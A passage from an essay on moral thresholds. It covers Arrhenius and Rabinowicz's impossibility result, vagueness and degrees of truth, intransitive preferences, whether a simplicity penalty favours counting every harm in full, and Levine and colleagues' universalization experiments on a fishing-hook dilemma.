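Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the best response may depend on the subject. For pleasures, they suggest that one might reject superiority altogether, because it seems strange that enough pleasures of one intensity could outweigh any number of pleasures that are only slightly less intense. They find superiority easier to accept for a life that contains several kinds of good, such as achievement, friendship and pleasure.

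Treating harms as incomparable doesn't entirely remove the break. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a version of their theorem for rankings that leave some pairs uncompared. There must still be a step at which no number of cases of the milder harm is worse than a certain number of cases of the more severe one. But those more severe cases no longer have to be worse than the milder ones.

Vagueness can weaken the argument in another way. Some philosophers use a logic in which claims have degrees of truth from 0 to 1. If each of the twelve steps is true to degree 0.95, one common version of this logic guarantees only that the conclusion is true to degree 0.4 or higher. Every step then looks plausible, but the conclusion doesn't. A doctor choosing between two groups of patients would still need some way to decide.

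Temkin and Rachels have defended giving up transitivity. The usual objection is that someone with circular preferences might pay for a series of exchanges, each of which she regards as an improvement, and end up with what she had at the start. Circular preferences also can't be represented by scores, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. A system that estimates such a person's preferences by assigning a score to each outcome would therefore have to treat some of her comparisons as errors.

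### What a simplicity penalty favours

A simplicity penalty favours counting every harm in full, because that rule needs only the weights. This advantage is small for an observer estimating someone's preferences. Placing a threshold at one of twelve steps takes less than 4 bits, or about 14 including the clause that adds the threshold to the rule, and five clear answers at 3.2 bits each would outweigh that. If the person consistently puts one death ahead of any number of headaches, the observer should soon conclude that she doesn't count every harm in full.

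He might still wonder whether her answers reflect her values. People have trouble imagining a trillion of anything, so the answers could come from her planner, the process that turns what she wants into behaviour. Simplicity can't settle this, for the same reason it couldn't explain why the man with the charity letters stopped giving after the tenth.

Simplicity is even weaker evidence about which moral view is correct. Gilboa and Samuelson argue for trying simple theories first, but their argument relies on later observations to rule out the wrong ones. Nobody will ever observe whether a trillion headaches are worse than a death, so the only further evidence is more moral judgements, which are what the two sides disagree about. Someone could value a simple moral theory because it explains many judgements at once, but it then has to explain them better than its rivals do.

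Critics who call a moral threshold arbitrary want a reason why saving one more life makes the difference, not a shorter description of the threshold. A threshold of 1,000 lives has a much shorter description than one of 983, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still asks why it should be 1,000 and not 900 or 2,000. If there were a reason of that kind, it would satisfy critics even if the threshold took hundreds of bits to state.

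### Where people put moral cut-offs

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studied moral judgements about cases that contain a threshold. In one story, twenty people are fishing on holiday at a lake when a powerful new hook becomes available. The fish population will be fine if fewer than three people use the hook, but will collapse if more than seven do. One of the twenty, John, wants to use it and knows that nobody else will, so his using it won't do any harm.

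When none of the others wanted the hook, 76% of participants said it was acceptable for John to use it. When all of them wanted it but had decided against it to protect the fish, only 44% did. John's action has the same results in both versions. Levine and colleagues conclude that some people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. They model the probability that someone finds the action acceptable as

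P = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here n is the number of people who want to use the hook, U(n) is how well things would go if they all did, τ is how strongly U(n) affects the judgement, and β is a general tendency to approve or disapprove.

A further experiment tested whether people just copy the others, who had decided not to use the hook. This time, everyone at the lake was interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing. 51% of participants found John's use of it acceptable if widespread use would destroy the fish, and 93% did if it would do no damage. The others behaved the same way in both versions, so copying can't explain the difference.

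People also considered more than John's own interests. In another version, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would destroy the fish if everyone used it but wouldn't hurt his business. 71% found his action acceptable when the others had no interest in the oil, compared with 42% when they did.

Levine and colleagues then varied the threshold, so that up to four people could safely use the hook in one version of the story and up to ten in another. Each participant judged the same action with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 other people interested in using the hook. Across these numbers, 55% of participants always approved and 18% always disapproved. The other 27% mostly stopped approving around the point where the hook would start to do damage, so they switched at a higher number when the lake could support more hooks. Half of the 700 people recruited had failed the comprehension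 questions, so these percentages describe only those who accepted the details of the story.

The people whose judgements changed had an obvious reason to switch where they did, and a lake with more fish would move that point. Their switch was also less sharp than the one in the story. When Levine and colleagues asked another group how things would go with different numbers of hooks, that group's ratings sloped slightly downwards even where the story implied no change. The model predicted moral judgements better with these ratings than with an exact step.

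Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker form of the same pattern. They heard about a boy who wanted to take a stone from a path for his collection, and they were more likely to approve if no other child wanted one. But of the 180 children who judged both versions, 79% gave the same answer to both.

These experiments don't show that people reject gerrymandered moral rules. Levine and colleagues point out that if John uses the hook on 17 July, his action fits several rules. One lets everybody use it, another lets only people named John use it, and a third lets everybody use it but only on that date. If there is only one John at the lake, letting everyone named John use the hook does no harm. Asking "what if everyone felt free to do that?" therefore counts against John's action only after people have settled which rule they are testing, and they can't use the question to justify choosing "everybody"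 over "everybody named John".
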